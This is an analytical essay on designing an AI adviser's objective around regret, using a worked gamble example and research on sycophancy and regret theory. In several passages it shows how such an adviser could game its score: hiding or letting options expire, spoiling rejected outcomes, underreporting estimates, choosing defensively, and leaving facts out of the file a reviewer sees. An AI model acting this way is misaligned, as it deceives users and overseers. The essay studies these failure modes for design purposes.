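Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, each with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, the accurate version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. The accurate version also averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. The baseline did not differ significantly from either sycophantic version on any of these ratings. A developer who relied on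 the ratings would choose the baseline over the accurate version, and the ratings would not show it if accuracy under pressure then fell from 60% to 9%.

This doesn't mean that people like wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in separate tasks, and the policy questions were matters of opinion. Their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed, so participants may have disliked how the accurate version expressed disagreement. Tone is probably not the whole explanation, though. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave three assistants the same instructions on tone, and 54.6% of 500 participants preferred the sycophantic one.

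In a second experiment, 198 participants each used one of the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions, despite the difference in approval.

### Ratings when people express regret

The evidence closest to Ana's case comes from a January 2026 study of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations that might give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values. It calls this disempowerment potential. One language model screened out conversations where these risks hardly arose, such as technical help, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of risk. In a check on 50 conversations, the stronger model's ratings matched a person's exactly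 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time.

Severe cases were rare among the 1.5 million conversations sampled from one week in December 2025. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations.

To see what users thought of such conversations, the researchers applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall. Anthropic warns that people who leave ratings may not be typical users, and that they probably rate unusually good or bad conversations more often. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so we can't tell whether the same person would have liked a more cautious reply less.

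Training on human preferences won't necessarily make this behaviour more common. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies by what people are likely to prefer. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers had Claude invent 3,600 conversations that invited a chatbot to confirm a doubtful belief or take over a decision, and kept 360 that were especially likely to draw disempowering replies. They then had Claude write 32 replies to each and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing this way didn't change the share of disempowering replies much.

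The share of thumbs-up ratings was much lower than the baseline, however, in conversations where users showed signs of having already acted against their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then come back to say things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. The low share is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret as evidence of harm, and people who express regret are unlikely to leave a thumbs-up. Ratings were also low where users seemed to have adopted moral judgements that weren't their own, but the researchers had no confirmed example of this to check their classifier against.

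Users who came to believe something false and acted on it still gave more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Most said they still believed it instead of expressing regret, even though some had lost money or damaged relationships. Like Ana when she never hears about the sure 3,000, they didn't know they had anything to regret. Collecting ratings later, as training on hindsight is meant to do, could count the regret of people who sent messages they wished they hadn't, but it would miss people who never found out they were wrong.

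## Forgone outcomes in place of the feeling of regret

If Ana turns down a sure sum for a gamble and loses, she may feel regret for two reasons. She got less than the sure sum, and she may blame herself for choosing badly. *Regret in Decision Making* (Connolly and Zeelenberg, 2002) bases its theory of regret on these two components, outcome comparison and self-blame. A designer who wants to replace felt regret with facts therefore needs a stand-in for each. The natural stand-in for the first is the forgone-outcome comparison, which is the difference between what a person got and what the rejected option would have given.

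The theory followed a dispute over whether regret requires responsibility. Connolly, Ordóñez and Coughlan (1997), in *Regret and Responsibility in the Evaluation of Decision Outcomes*, ran five experiments about imaginary people who had identical gains or losses. Some had made the choice themselves, while an arbitrary outside process had decided for others. Who or what made the choice had no significant effect on how participants evaluated the results. Zeelenberg, van Dijk and Manstead (1998), in *Reconsidering the Relation between Regret and Responsibility*, objected that the main question, how happy each person would be, was a poor measure of regret.

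They repeated the basic design with 60 Dutch students. Participants read about Alan, who started in an excellent class and ended up in an acceptable one, either because he decided to switch or because a computer moved him. On a scale from 1 to 9, participants rated his regret at 7.23 if he had decided and 3.53 if the computer had. Their ratings of his happiness hardly differed, as in the earlier experiments, and they expected him to be more disappointed when the computer was responsible. In a second experiment with 80 students, the regret ratings were 7.70 and 2.95. The gap is large, though all of these participants were guessing at someone else's feelings.

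An adviser that makes Ana's decisions for her is in much the same position as that computer. If its objective counts felt regret, it may be able to raise its score just by taking over her decisions, because she would blame herself less for the losses. Taking over her decisions doesn't raise the score if the objective compares forgone outcomes instead, because the gap between 0 and 3,000 is the same whoever made the choice.

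Felt regret can also rest on a mistaken comparison. PsyPost's *New psychology research uncovers a hidden source of regret* (2022) describes a study of mostly white American participants that found that people overestimate how good the alternatives they gave up would have been, and that this contributes to their regret. If Ana believes a rejected investment would have paid 6,000 when it would have paid 4,000, part of her regret is about money she could never have had, and a comparison based on the actual payoff leaves that part out.

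### Regret as a formula

Economists wrote down the comparison long before this dispute. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, suggests that expected utility theory may seem to fail because money alone doesn't fully describe an outcome. Someone who learns how things turned out may discover that another option would have been better. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, give this version of Bell's formula:

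value = x + f(x − y), where f(r) = 1 − e^(−λr).

Here x is what the person receives, y is what the rejected option would have given, and λ is a positive number that controls how steeply regret grows. If the chosen option did better, f adds at most 1 for rejoicing. If it did worse, f subtracts an amount that grows exponentially with the gap.

Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory in the same year. They give each result a utility c, the value it would have if the person had received it without choosing it. They then add a term R for regret or rejoicing, so the value becomes c(x) + R(c(x) − c(y)), where R(0) = 0 and R rises with the difference. In both theories, a person averages these values over everything that might happen.

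Ana's choice depends heavily on λ. When λ is 0.002, the penalty for missing 3,000 is about 402, and the gamble is worth more than the sure sum, at 3,120 against 2,995. When λ is 0.003, the penalty rises to about 8,102. The gamble's value then falls to 1,580, while the sure sum's value drops only to 2,985.

Regret theorists added the term to represent a feeling. But x and y are amounts of money, so a system can compute the term without knowing how Ana feels.

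### Why the fact might matter by itself

Bradley and Stefánsson reject "ethical actualism", the assumption that only what actually happens matters. This assumption is why it may seem odd to deduct anything for a payment that never happened if Ana feels nothing. In one of their examples, a person turns down a secure job for a more exciting one and then becomes unemployed. Her unemployment may be even worse because she could have had the secure job and regrets turning it down. But they think that what might have been can also matter for reasons other than regret, as in the kidney case, where people care that the patient who died had a chance.

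Their theory gives a value to each combination of what happens and what would have happened under some other condition. Ana, for example, considers winning nothing after a risky choice worse if a different choice would definitely have won something. They show that a person with such preferences can still be maximising a consistent measure of value. This measure, from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, averages the value of the different ways in which a statement could turn out true. But such a person can't be maximising expected utility, at least if the outcomes leave out what might have been.

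Bradley and Stefánsson think it isn't enough to redescribe an outcome as regretted or unfair without explaining what makes it so. They explain both as a relation between what happened and what could have happened. They admit that this explanation is incomplete, because it doesn't tell us why people care about that relation. It is still more useful to a designer than a label, because a program can check whether a safe offer existed but can't check for "regret" without going back to Ana's feelings.

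### Ana's choice scored on the facts

The stand-in uses the shortfall, which is the amount by which the rejected option would have beaten the chosen one, or zero if it would have done no better. The objective is Ana's money minus a penalty that depends on the shortfall. The simplest penalty is the shortfall itself. Another is its square divided by 1,000, which penalizes one large shortfall much more than several small ones.

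| Option | Average money | Shortfall if the draw wins (0.8) | Shortfall if the draw loses (0.2) | Score with linear penalty | Score with squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure sum | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| Gamble | 3,200 | 0 | 3,000 | 2,600 | 1,400 |

For example, the squared penalty for losing the gamble is 3,000² ÷ 1,000 = 9,000. A loss occurs one time in five, so the average penalty is 1,800 and the gamble scores 3,200 − 1,800 = 1,400.

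Comforting Ana or hiding the sure sum from her no longer raises the adviser's score. When the objective counted felt regret, gambling and then comforting her scored 3,100, and hiding the sure sum scored 3,200. Both plans now score the same as the plain gamble, 2,600 with the linear penalty and 1,400 with the squared one, because nothing the adviser says to Ana can change the shortfall.

With the linear penalty, however, the adviser takes the gamble, and this time nobody comforts Ana when she loses. The scores are the same as when she felt regret and always saw the draw. The option with the higher average payout wins because money minus the shortfall equals twice the money, minus the larger of the two results. The larger result is the same whichever option the adviser picks, so only the money affects the choice. The penalty doubles the gamble's lead from 200 to 400 without changing the advice.

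The squared penalty does change the advice, and a much lighter one would too. At one fifth of the weight, both options score 2,840, and any higher weight favours the sure sum. The penalty also makes the advice depend on the stakes. Between 300 for certain and an 80% chance of 400, the gamble scores higher at the original weight, by 302 to 292. Many people would accept more risk with small sums, but a designer who picked the formula for convenience would have chosen this pattern by accident.

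Ana's past decisions may not reveal which penalty suits her. Bell's follow-up paper, *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret*, traces risk aversion to two sources: each extra sum of money is worth less than the last, and people want to avoid regret. If Ana has always taken the safe option, either could be the reason, and each would require a different objective.

The sure sum's score is also strange. It falls from 3,000 to 2,200 because the gamble would have paid more in four cases out of five, even though Ana never learns how the gamble would have turned out. Zeelenberg and colleagues cite research showing that people choose options to avoid learning such outcomes. The deduction is right if Ana would want to have chosen well even without knowing the outcome, but not if she only wants to avoid a bad feeling, because she can't regret an outcome she never learns. The adviser needs to know which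 she wants and can't find that out from the formula.

Bradley and Stefánsson's preference suggests a narrower penalty that avoids this problem. The objective could deduct 3,000 only if Ana ends up with nothing when another option would definitely have paid. The sure sum then scores 3,000 and the gamble 2,600, the same as when we counted Ana's regret and nobody soothed her. The weakness is that the penalty applies only when the other option was certain to pay. If the safe offer had one chance in a thousand of falling through, the deduction would disappear, and the gamble would score higher, by 3,200 to 2,997.

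### Is such an objective coherent?

Statisticians have recently debated objectives of this kind because doctors might want them. Suppose a doctor thinks it worse to kill a patient with an experimental drug than to withhold it from a patient it would have saved. To apply that rule, she has to consider how each patient would have done on the other treatment. Koch and colleagues call a utility "standard" if it depends only on the decision and its result. A counterfactual utility also depends on what would have happened under the other options.

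Critics have complained that counterfactual utilities violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Koch and colleagues reply that this depends on what counts as an outcome. They define an outcome as the combination of what the person chose, what it gave her, and what each other option would have given her. The score is a probability-weighted average over these combinations, so it is an expected utility over a longer list of outcomes. All the axioms, including independence, hold for this longer list.

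This approach also redescribes outcomes, but does so systematically. Baccelli and Mongin complained that redescriptions include regret only in the one cell where a theorist needs it. That complaint no longer applies, since every cell now includes the forgone results. Their charge of triviality is harder to answer, since Ana's choices still satisfy independence only because each outcome now includes which ticket she chose. So a designer can learn very little from coherence alone about which counterfactual utility to use.

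The proof is more useful for locating the disagreement, because Koch and colleagues identify the extra axiom that turns a counterfactual utility back into a standard one. This axiom, which is close to ethical actualism, requires indifference between two situations with the same decision and the same odds of each result, whatever the other options would have given. Someone who thinks forgone outcomes shouldn't count has to defend it separately, because it doesn't follow from the other four axioms.

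### The Russian roulette objection

Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil (2025) showed with an example that a counterfactual utility can give terrible advice. A person has to play one of two games of Russian roulette, the first with a one-in-six chance of death and the second with a one-in-seven chance. The second is obviously better. Suppose the objective gives 1 point for choosing the first game when the person survives it but would have died in the second, and half a point for choosing the second when the person survives it but would have died in the first.

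If the games are independent, the chance that the player would survive the first and die in the second is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. The chance of the reverse is 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42. The first game therefore scores 5/42 and the second ½ × 6/42 = 3/42. The second game scores 1/21 less than the first, so the objective recommends the first game, which is more likely to kill the player.

Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge deciding whether to release a defendant or demand cash bail, which may mean detention. Without bail, 5/6 of defendants would avoid rearrest before trial, and with it 6/7 would. If a defendant's outcomes with and without bail are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14% of defendants and causes one for about 12%. A judge might reasonably think the harm the state causes matters more than the harm it prevents, and so prefer release even though it leads to slightly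 more rearrests overall. On this view, the utility function in the roulette example was silly, but standard utility functions can be silly too.

That answers the charge that the method is incoherent. It is a weaker argument for using the method, because a standard utility can also favor release. Koch and colleagues mention one that subtracts a fixed cost c for choosing the second option. With the bail numbers, any c above 1/42 is enough, and the judge needn't know what would have happened to anyone. The two objectives differ only in cases where the forgone result is what matters. In a 2026 blog post on their paper, Gelman remains unpersuaded and adds that regret, as decision theorists use the idea, has never made sense to him.

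Gelman and Mikhaeil proposed a repair that replaces what would have happened to the individual player with each game's survival probability in the utility function. The objective then gives the second game half a point for having the better odds, so the second game wins by 0.5. Koch and colleagues object that there are many ways to make this substitution. For example, one can write the original rule as ½(1 − y₀)y₁ − y₀(1 − y₁), where y₀ and y₁ are 1 if the player would survive the first and second games and 0 otherwise. This version gives the same answers as the original for every individual, but substituting 5/6 and 6/7 gives −1/21 again. They also prove that, under mild conditions, repairs of this kind recommend the same option as some objective that ignores forgone outcomes. A designer who adopted one to avoid hard questions about individuals would therefore lose the comparison that the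 stand-in was supposed to capture.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

Amit Sawant and Mats Stensrud raised another objection, that counterfactual utilities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Koch and colleagues give a simple example with three tickets, each of which pays one of three amounts with equal probability:

- A pays 2, 4 or 9.
- B pays 1, 6 or 8.
- C pays 3, 5 or 7.

All three pay 5 on average. Suppose the draws are independent and an adviser scores 1 whenever its ticket beats the one it rejected. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible combinations. An adviser that holds A would therefore pay a small fee to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A.

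The reply is that the comparison is among six situations rather than three tickets, because holding A after rejecting B differs from holding A after rejecting C. The first scores 5/9 and the second 4/9, and a ranking of all six contains no cycle. This is formally correct, but Ana would still have paid three fees to end up with the ticket she started with.

A designer can avoid the problem by scoring all the options together. If each ticket scores a point for every other ticket it beats, all three average 5/9 + 4/9 = 1 point, so there is no reason to swap. Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, extend regret theory to larger sets of options in a different way. In their version, a person with circular preferences over pairs doesn't cycle endlessly, and nobody can trade her into bankruptcy.

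Koch and colleagues restate a theorem that, for choices between two options at a time, circles are impossible only if the utility is the sum of two parts. The first is a value for what the person gets, and the second is a term that stays the same if we swap the chosen and rejected results. The linear penalty has this form, since it gives a utility of twice the money received minus the larger of the two results. But the second term can't affect the choice, so any utility of this form gives the same advice as a standard one. The squared penalty doesn't have this form. It can change Ana's advice, but it can also produce circles for some sets of tickets. When options are compared two at a time, a designer can't depart from the standard advice without also allowing circles.

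### Results that nobody can observe

In Ana's first choice, the shortfall is easy to work out because one option always pays 3,000. It is harder when both options are risky. For example, when the choice is between a ticket with a 20% chance of 4,000 and one with a 25% chance of 3,000, their scores under the squared penalty depend on how the two draws are connected.

| Ticket | Score if both tickets need the same first draw to succeed | Score if the tickets have independent draws |
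|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 350 | −1,000 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 550 | −1,700 |

In the first column, both tickets pay nothing unless Ana passes the same one-in-four draw, so a large shortfall is rare. In the second, one ticket often pays when the other doesn't. Each ticket has the same chance of each prize in both columns, yet the adviser should recommend the safer ticket in one column and the riskier ticket in the other.

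The organiser of a lottery knows how the draws are connected, but nobody knows how the outcomes of two jobs or two medical treatments are connected, because a person takes one and we never see how she would have done with the other. Even a huge trial of both treatments would show the survival rate for each but not how many patients would survive on one and die on the other. In the roulette example, the survival rates are compatible with any difference in score from −5/84 to +1/84, so they don't determine which game the objective favours. Koch and colleagues note that a designer can calculate such limits and narrow them with further assumptions or data, but that the limits may still be too wide to yield a recommendation.

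Earlier work by Koch and Imai showed that we can estimate a counterfactual utility's score, whatever the true connection between the options, if and only if the utility is additive, meaning a sum of separate terms with one for each option's result. A penalty on the squared gap isn't additive, because it depends on two results at once. With only two options, as in Ana's case, every additive utility leads to the same choice as some standard utility, which ignores forgone outcomes. With three or more options, an additive utility can lead to choices that no standard utility would.

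Some critics conclude that we should abandon the approach. Koch and colleagues quote Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, who call it "dangerously misguided", and Aaron Sarvet and Stensrud, who object to basing public policy on groups that nobody can observe, such as patients whom only one treatment would save. Koch and colleagues answer that it isn't a statistician's job to tell decision-makers what to care about. That seems reasonable when the decision-maker is a doctor or a judge, who can explain the assumption and take responsibility for it. An adviser that makes thousands of choices would apply an untestable assumption each time, and its clients would have no way to notice if the assumption was wrong.

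### Choosing what there is to forgo

The shortfall depends on which options Ana had, and the adviser may have some control over them. Suppose it lets the sure offer expire and then takes the gamble. If the objective counts only the options still open, Ana has forgone nothing, and the plan scores the full 3,200, more than any score in the earlier table. The objective no longer rewards hiding the sure sum from Ana, but it does reward getting rid of it. This is worse for her, because she could have discovered an offer that was only hidden.

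Extra options can matter even if nobody would take them. Koch and colleagues show that the ranking of two options can depend on a third that isn't available. A version of this happens with Ana if the squared penalty applies to the gap between her result and the best rejected one. Suppose she is also offered a reckless bet on the same draw, which pays 5,000 if the draw wins and costs her 10,000 if it loses. When the draw wins, the sure sum now falls short by 2,000 and the gamble by 1,000. The sure sum's score drops from 2,200 to −200 and the gamble's from 1,400 to 600, so the advice switches from the sure sum to the gamble.

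Finding the reckless bet also lowers the best score the adviser can get. The more investments it looks into, the more likely it is that one of them would have done better than the one it chose. This objective therefore gives the adviser a reason to stop searching early, unless it expects to find something good enough to make up for the larger penalty.

A designer can fix the list of options before the adviser acts, so the sure offer counts as forgone even after it expires. With the squared penalty, letting the offer lapse then scores only 1,400. But someone has to draw up the list, and the adviser is often the one who knows what is on the market.

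An adviser may also be able to influence the results of the options it rejected. If the designer measures those results by observation, an adviser that takes the sure sum and then spoils the draw raises its score from 2,200 to 3,000. Ana's adviser probably can't do that, but a system that trades on a large scale can move the prices of assets it didn't buy. If nobody can observe a rejected option, the designer needs an estimate of what it would have paid, and an adviser that supplies the estimate can reduce its own penalty by making it too low.

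## Decision justifiability in place of felt regret

Comparing forgone outcomes leaves out self-blame, the other component of regret. The stand-in for self-blame is decision justifiability, which is whether good reasons supported a choice given the information available at the time. Those reasons exist before any draw takes place, so judging them, unlike comparing forgone outcomes, doesn't require knowing how a rejected option turned out or how the draws behind two options are connected. An adviser also gains nothing by spoiling a draw after rejecting it. But "good reasons" is a much vaguer idea than an amount of money.

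### Four parameters

Whether a decision is justifiable depends on four things that a designer has to specify: the audience, the standard of reasons, the information, and the time as of which the decision is judged. The decision is justifiable if the reasons available at that time would satisfy a member of that audience who applied the standard correctly.

Whether a decision seems justifiable depends on the audience, because people can accept reasons they know others would reject. In *The Effects of Action, Normality, and Decision Carefulness on Anticipated Regret*, Reb and Connolly (2007) imagine a mother who decides against vaccinating her child because of a dream or a fortune-teller's advice. She may feel entirely justified, yet give a sceptical listener quite different reasons.

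The standard determines which reasons count, and it can vary with the kind of decision. Reb and Connolly suggest that careful analysis justifies a medical decision for a child but may seem out of place in choosing a spouse. For a small bet, "I simply felt like it" might be enough.

A football study described in *Regret Aversion in Reason-based Choice* (Connolly and Reb, 2011) shows why the information matters. People judged how much a coach would regret losing a match. They expected more regret from a coach who had changed a winning team than from one who had left it alone, but the reverse if the team had been losing. For Ana's adviser, the designer must decide whether to count the information the adviser had, the information it recorded, or the information it could have found with reasonable effort.

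The last parameter is the time at which the choice is judged. A 0.8 chance of 4,000 is a good reason to gamble before the draw, even though the sure sum would have been better if the gamble loses. The designer has to set this time to the moment of decision, or the stand-in becomes a comparison with the forgone outcome again.

A decision can feel justified, come with a justification, or turn out well without being justifiable in this sense. Ana may feel justified only because her adviser falsely told her that the sure offer would have fallen through. An adviser may be able to justify a choice it made on other grounds, and perhaps the opposite choice as well. If Ana gave up 3,000 for a one-in-ten chance of 4,000 and won, she would be richer, but on the odds alone she would have had no good reason to take the bet.

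### What the experiments measured

Reb and Connolly tested whether perceived justifiability explains how much regret people expect to feel. Students read about a mother deciding whether to vaccinate her child against flu. The illness and the vaccine's side effects were about equally likely and equally bad, and in every version the child was very sick for almost three weeks. The students imagined being the mother and rated their regret from 0 to 10.

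In the first study, 76 students expected more regret if the mother had not vaccinated (8.18) than if she had (6.76), and judged not vaccinating less justifiable. Each student read about two mothers, one who did what most people she knew had done and one who did the opposite. Students expected slightly less regret from the one who conformed (7.09 against 7.68), but only when they could compare the two.

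The other studies varied how carefully the mother decided. The careful mother talked to doctors, read medical journals and thought hard, while the careless one did none of this.

| Participants | Regret after a careful decision | Regret after a careless decision |
|---|---|---|
| 180 students in the United States | 5.64 | 7.67 |
| 190 students in Singapore | 7.03 | 8.08 |
| 166 students in the United States | 6.49 | 7.52 |

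Some of the 180 students in the first row learned nothing about how the mother had decided. They expected regret of 7.56, almost the same as for a careless decision, so a good process seems to reduce regret more than a bad one adds to it.

Reb and Connolly then used mediation analysis, which checks whether an effect shrinks after accounting for a third variable. The effects of vaccinating and of deciding carefully shrank after they accounted for perceived justifiability, and in Singapore the effect of vaccinating disappeared. They caution that this evidence is correlational, because they never varied justifiability directly. Another weakness is that for the 180 American students, they measured justifiability by asking about self-blame and reversing the score. Self-blame is so close to regret that the strong link with regret they found there may partly come from asking nearly the same question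 twice. In the first and last studies, they instead asked whether the mother had made a good choice and a justifiable decision, and the link was weaker but still clear.

Connolly and Reb asked the reverse question, whether the thought of regret makes people want better reasons. They used two known quirks of choice. To test the first, they had 70 students consider two imaginary jobs, one average in every way and the other with some excellent features and some terrible ones. People tend to favor the mixed job more when they have to select a job than when they have to reject one, because its extreme features give them reasons both to select it and to reject it. The effect appeared in the control group but was not significant among students who first read that they would have plenty of time to regret a bad choice.

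The second quirk became stronger. Students adjusted the ride quality of an expensive bicycle until they liked it as much as a cheap one, then chose between them. About 72% chose the bicycle that was better on the feature they had called more important, compared with about 94% of those reminded that they might regret their choice. A separate group of 32 students had already judged this way of breaking a tie far more reasonable than letting the choice depend on whether one is selecting or rejecting. So the prospect of regret seems to have reduced the influence of a reason that students thought poor and increased the influence of one they thought sound.

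It also matters whom people have to satisfy. Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013), in *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, gave 242 students a choice of three jobs or three job candidates. In one version, job A scored 5 for flexible hours and 80 for location, job B scored 7 and 66, and job C scored 7 and 54. Job C is a decoy. Nobody should want it, because B is just as flexible and better located, but including it makes people more likely to choose B. Across all versions, 68% of the control group chose the option that the decoy favoured. The share fell to 41% among students warned that they might regret their choice. It was 76% among those told they would have to explain their choice in an essay for a graduate student to evaluate, which was not significantly different from the control group.

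The researchers think the justification "at least it beats one of the others" may satisfy other people, or the person choosing if they aren't paying attention, but fails under closer scrutiny. If a reviewer scores an AI adviser on its explanations, the adviser is in the same position as the students who expected to write an essay, whose choices were no better than the control group's.

*The impact of doubt on the experience of regret* (Van de Calseyde, Zeelenberg and Evers, 2018) reports the largest set of studies, with six sets and two pilots totalling 2,268 participants. In one study, 403 people imagined booking one of two hotels and later learning that the other was better. Those whose story included doubts after the booking expected regret of 5.43 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.00 for the others. Doubts before the booking made no significant difference. In a quiz with real money,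 262 people gave the wrong capital of Brazil, and those who had felt more doubt while waiting for the result regretted their answer more.

The researchers conclude that doubt increases regret by increasing self-blame. They tested this with a game in which players decided whether to trust a stranger with money. Among the 85 players who chose wrongly, those with more doubt blamed themselves more. But doubt predicted regret only among players who had refused to trust someone trustworthy. Players who trusted a partner and were betrayed regretted it whether or not they had doubted.

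These doubts came too late to be reasons for or against the decision. In the hotel story, Ana makes the same booking with the same information whether or not she doubts it later. Her doubts change her regret but not the justifiability of the booking, unless they draw attention to a reason she overlooked. An adviser scored on felt regret could therefore gain by keeping her from having second thoughts. If it is scored on how justifiable the decision was at the time, her later doubts don't affect the score.

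All of these studies measured how justifiable a decision seemed to someone. None compared decisions that met an objective standard with decisions that only appeared to meet it. The studies support the idea that people care about having good reasons, since students dropped a poor reason when they thought harder about it. But they don't show whether an adviser that meets a designer's standard would give people what they care about.

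### Feeling justified without better reasons

Chatbots can change how justified people feel in their actions without changing the actions or the reasons for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for half of the participants and as the opposite for the rest.

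Afterwards, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. In another experiment, 804 people imagined having done something that users of an online forum had judged wrong, then read one reply from an AI. Those who read a flattering reply felt 62% more in the right and were 28% less willing to repair the relationship. The published version, under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), added an experiment with 801 people, where the differences were 43% and 21%. Whether participants were told that the reply came from a person or an AI had no significant effect on either result.

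Cheng and colleagues assigned people to the two versions at random, so the flattered group had no better reasons on average for what they had done. The experiments therefore show that how justified people feel can change without any change in how justified they are. They don't show how much of the difference flattery alone caused, because the other chatbot condemned the user. The researchers had no neutral version for comparison, and they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody established who was right in the real conflicts, and the verdict in the imaginary ones came from a forum whose standards some people may not share.

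Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". Ana might likewise describe her adviser as impartial after it assured her she had done nothing wrong. If the adviser's objective included how justified she felt, that assurance would raise its score, just as soothing her regret would.

### Ana's choice under three standards

Suppose the objective is Ana's money minus a penalty for poor justification. Under the simplest standard, a decision should have the highest average payout, and the penalty is the amount by which its average payout falls short of the highest. The gamble has the highest average, 3,200, so it has no penalty and scores 3,200. The sure sum of 3,000 falls short by 200, so it scores 3,000 − 200 = 2,800.

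The penalty is the same whether the draw wins or loses, and nothing the adviser tells Ana afterwards can change it. But it doesn't change the advice, because it doubles the gamble's lead from 200 to 400, as the linear penalty on forgone money does. Allowing for the declining value of extra money doesn't change the advice either, because on the values we gave Ana at the start, the gamble is still slightly better if only money counts.

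A more tolerant standard accepts caution as a good reason, so the sure sum has no penalty and scores 3,000, against 3,200 for the gamble. The adviser still takes the gamble, because this standard permits caution without requiring it. When good reasons support both options, the choice depends on the rest of the objective, which here is the average payout.

The advice reverses only if the standard counts risking a sure sum as a fault. Suppose the standard allows caution but deducts 500 from any decision that gives up a sure sum for a gamble. The gamble now scores 2,700, so the adviser takes the sure sum.

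| What the standard requires | Sure sum | Gamble | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest average payout | 2,800 | 3,200 | Gamble |
| The highest average payout or a cautious choice | 3,000 | 3,200 | Gamble |
| As above, but never risking a sure sum | 3,000 | 2,700 | Sure sum |

Any deduction above 200 would be enough. A designer might prefer to deduct only after a loss, since that is when people tend to blame themselves. The deduction would then have to exceed 1,000, because a loss happens one time in five. The decision's score would also depend on luck, which the stand-in was meant to avoid.

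The third standard also reproduces Ana's other choice. Neither a 20% chance of 4,000 nor a 25% chance of 3,000 offers a sure sum, so the adviser compares their averages, 800 and 750, and chooses the first. Together, the two choices form the pattern Allais thought a prudent person could defend. But the adviser follows it only because the designer decided that giving up certainty needs a special excuse, which is the point Allais and Samuelson disagreed about. Someone who sides with Samuelson would call the deduction a mistake in the standard. Replacing "regret" with "justifiability" leaves the dispute unsettled and hides it in a definition that Ana may never see.

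### Regret without blame, and reasons the standard omits

People also regret decisions they made for good reasons. The students in Reb and Connolly's studies still expected regret at or above the middle of the scale after a careful decision. The child was just as sick, however good the reasons for the decision were. Under either of the first two standards, Ana's adviser takes the gamble, which leaves her with nothing one time in five. She may accept that the choice was reasonable and still wish she had the 3,000, but the objective deducts nothing for that regret.

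A designer who wants to cover both components of regret needs both stand-ins. For example, the objective could subtract 200 from the sure sum's score for the average money it gives up, and subtract 3,000 from the gamble's score whenever Ana ends up with nothing but another option would definitely have paid. The sure sum then scores 2,800 and the gamble averages 3,200 − 600 = 2,600, so the adviser takes the sure sum. Any penalty above 2,000 for the bad outcome would have the same effect. The combined objective also has both stand-ins' weaknesses, including the sudden change in advice when the safe offer is not quite certain.

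The other loss is harder to measure. Ana may want to invest in a friend's business out of loyalty, or avoid a company because of something that happened to her family. A standard based on payouts and risks would treat these choices as unjustified. A looser standard that accepts any reason Ana sincerely gives would protect them, but it would depend on her state of mind, which the adviser could influence. A reason that first occurs to her while talking with the adviser is much less reliable evidence of what she cares about than her loyalty to her friend, which is fairly stable.

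People also disagree about which reasons are good. In Singapore, where over 96% of people vaccinate, students expected more regret from not vaccinating even if the mother had decided carefully. In the American study with the same design, regret was the same whether or not she had vaccinated, for both careful and careless decisions. An adviser that used one standard for both groups would misjudge at least one of them. A designer could use a local standard instead, but then doing what most people do might count as a good reason even when most people are wrong.

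### Choosing what is easy to defend

In human organisations, having to be able to defend decisions can lead people to make worse ones. A manager makes a defensive decision when they choose an option they believe is worse for the organisation in order to protect themselves. For *C. Y. A*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a public administration, who said that, on average, 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions in the past year had been defensive. According to the Max Planck Society's summary of the research, the worse option may be more convenient, meet less resistance or ensure that someone else gets the blame.

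The penalty is enough to make an AI adviser behave this way, even if it has no fear for its job. Suppose it finds an investment for Ana that averages 3,400. Its reasons for choosing the investment are good but hard to document, so a reviewer would reject them 30% of the time, and each rejection lowers the adviser's score by 1,000. The investment therefore scores 3,400 − 300 = 3,100. The ordinary gamble scores its full 3,200 because its odds are printed on the ticket and, under the first standard, no reviewer would object. The adviser picks the gamble, and Ana gets 200 less on average. It does this whenever the investment's chance of rejection is above 20%.

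A smaller penalty would make defensive choices less common, but it would also do less to discourage bad ones. *Coping with uncertainty*, an experiment with 315 managers, tested another approach. It was based on the idea that managers make fewer defensive decisions when they feel psychologically safe and trust their leaders' conduct, because they are less uncertain about the consequences if something goes wrong. The equivalent for an AI adviser might be a reviewer whose verdicts are more predictable. If the chance of wrongly rejecting the better investment fell from 30% to 10%, that investment would score 3,300 and the adviser would choose it.

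### Ways to look justified

The adviser may also be able to change what the reviewer sees. Under the third standard, the gamble's score drops by 500 because it puts a sure sum at risk. Hiding the sure offer from Ana after a loss no longer improves the score, but if the adviser leaves the offer out of her file, a reviewer who sees only the file finds nothing wrong, and the gamble scores 3,200 again.

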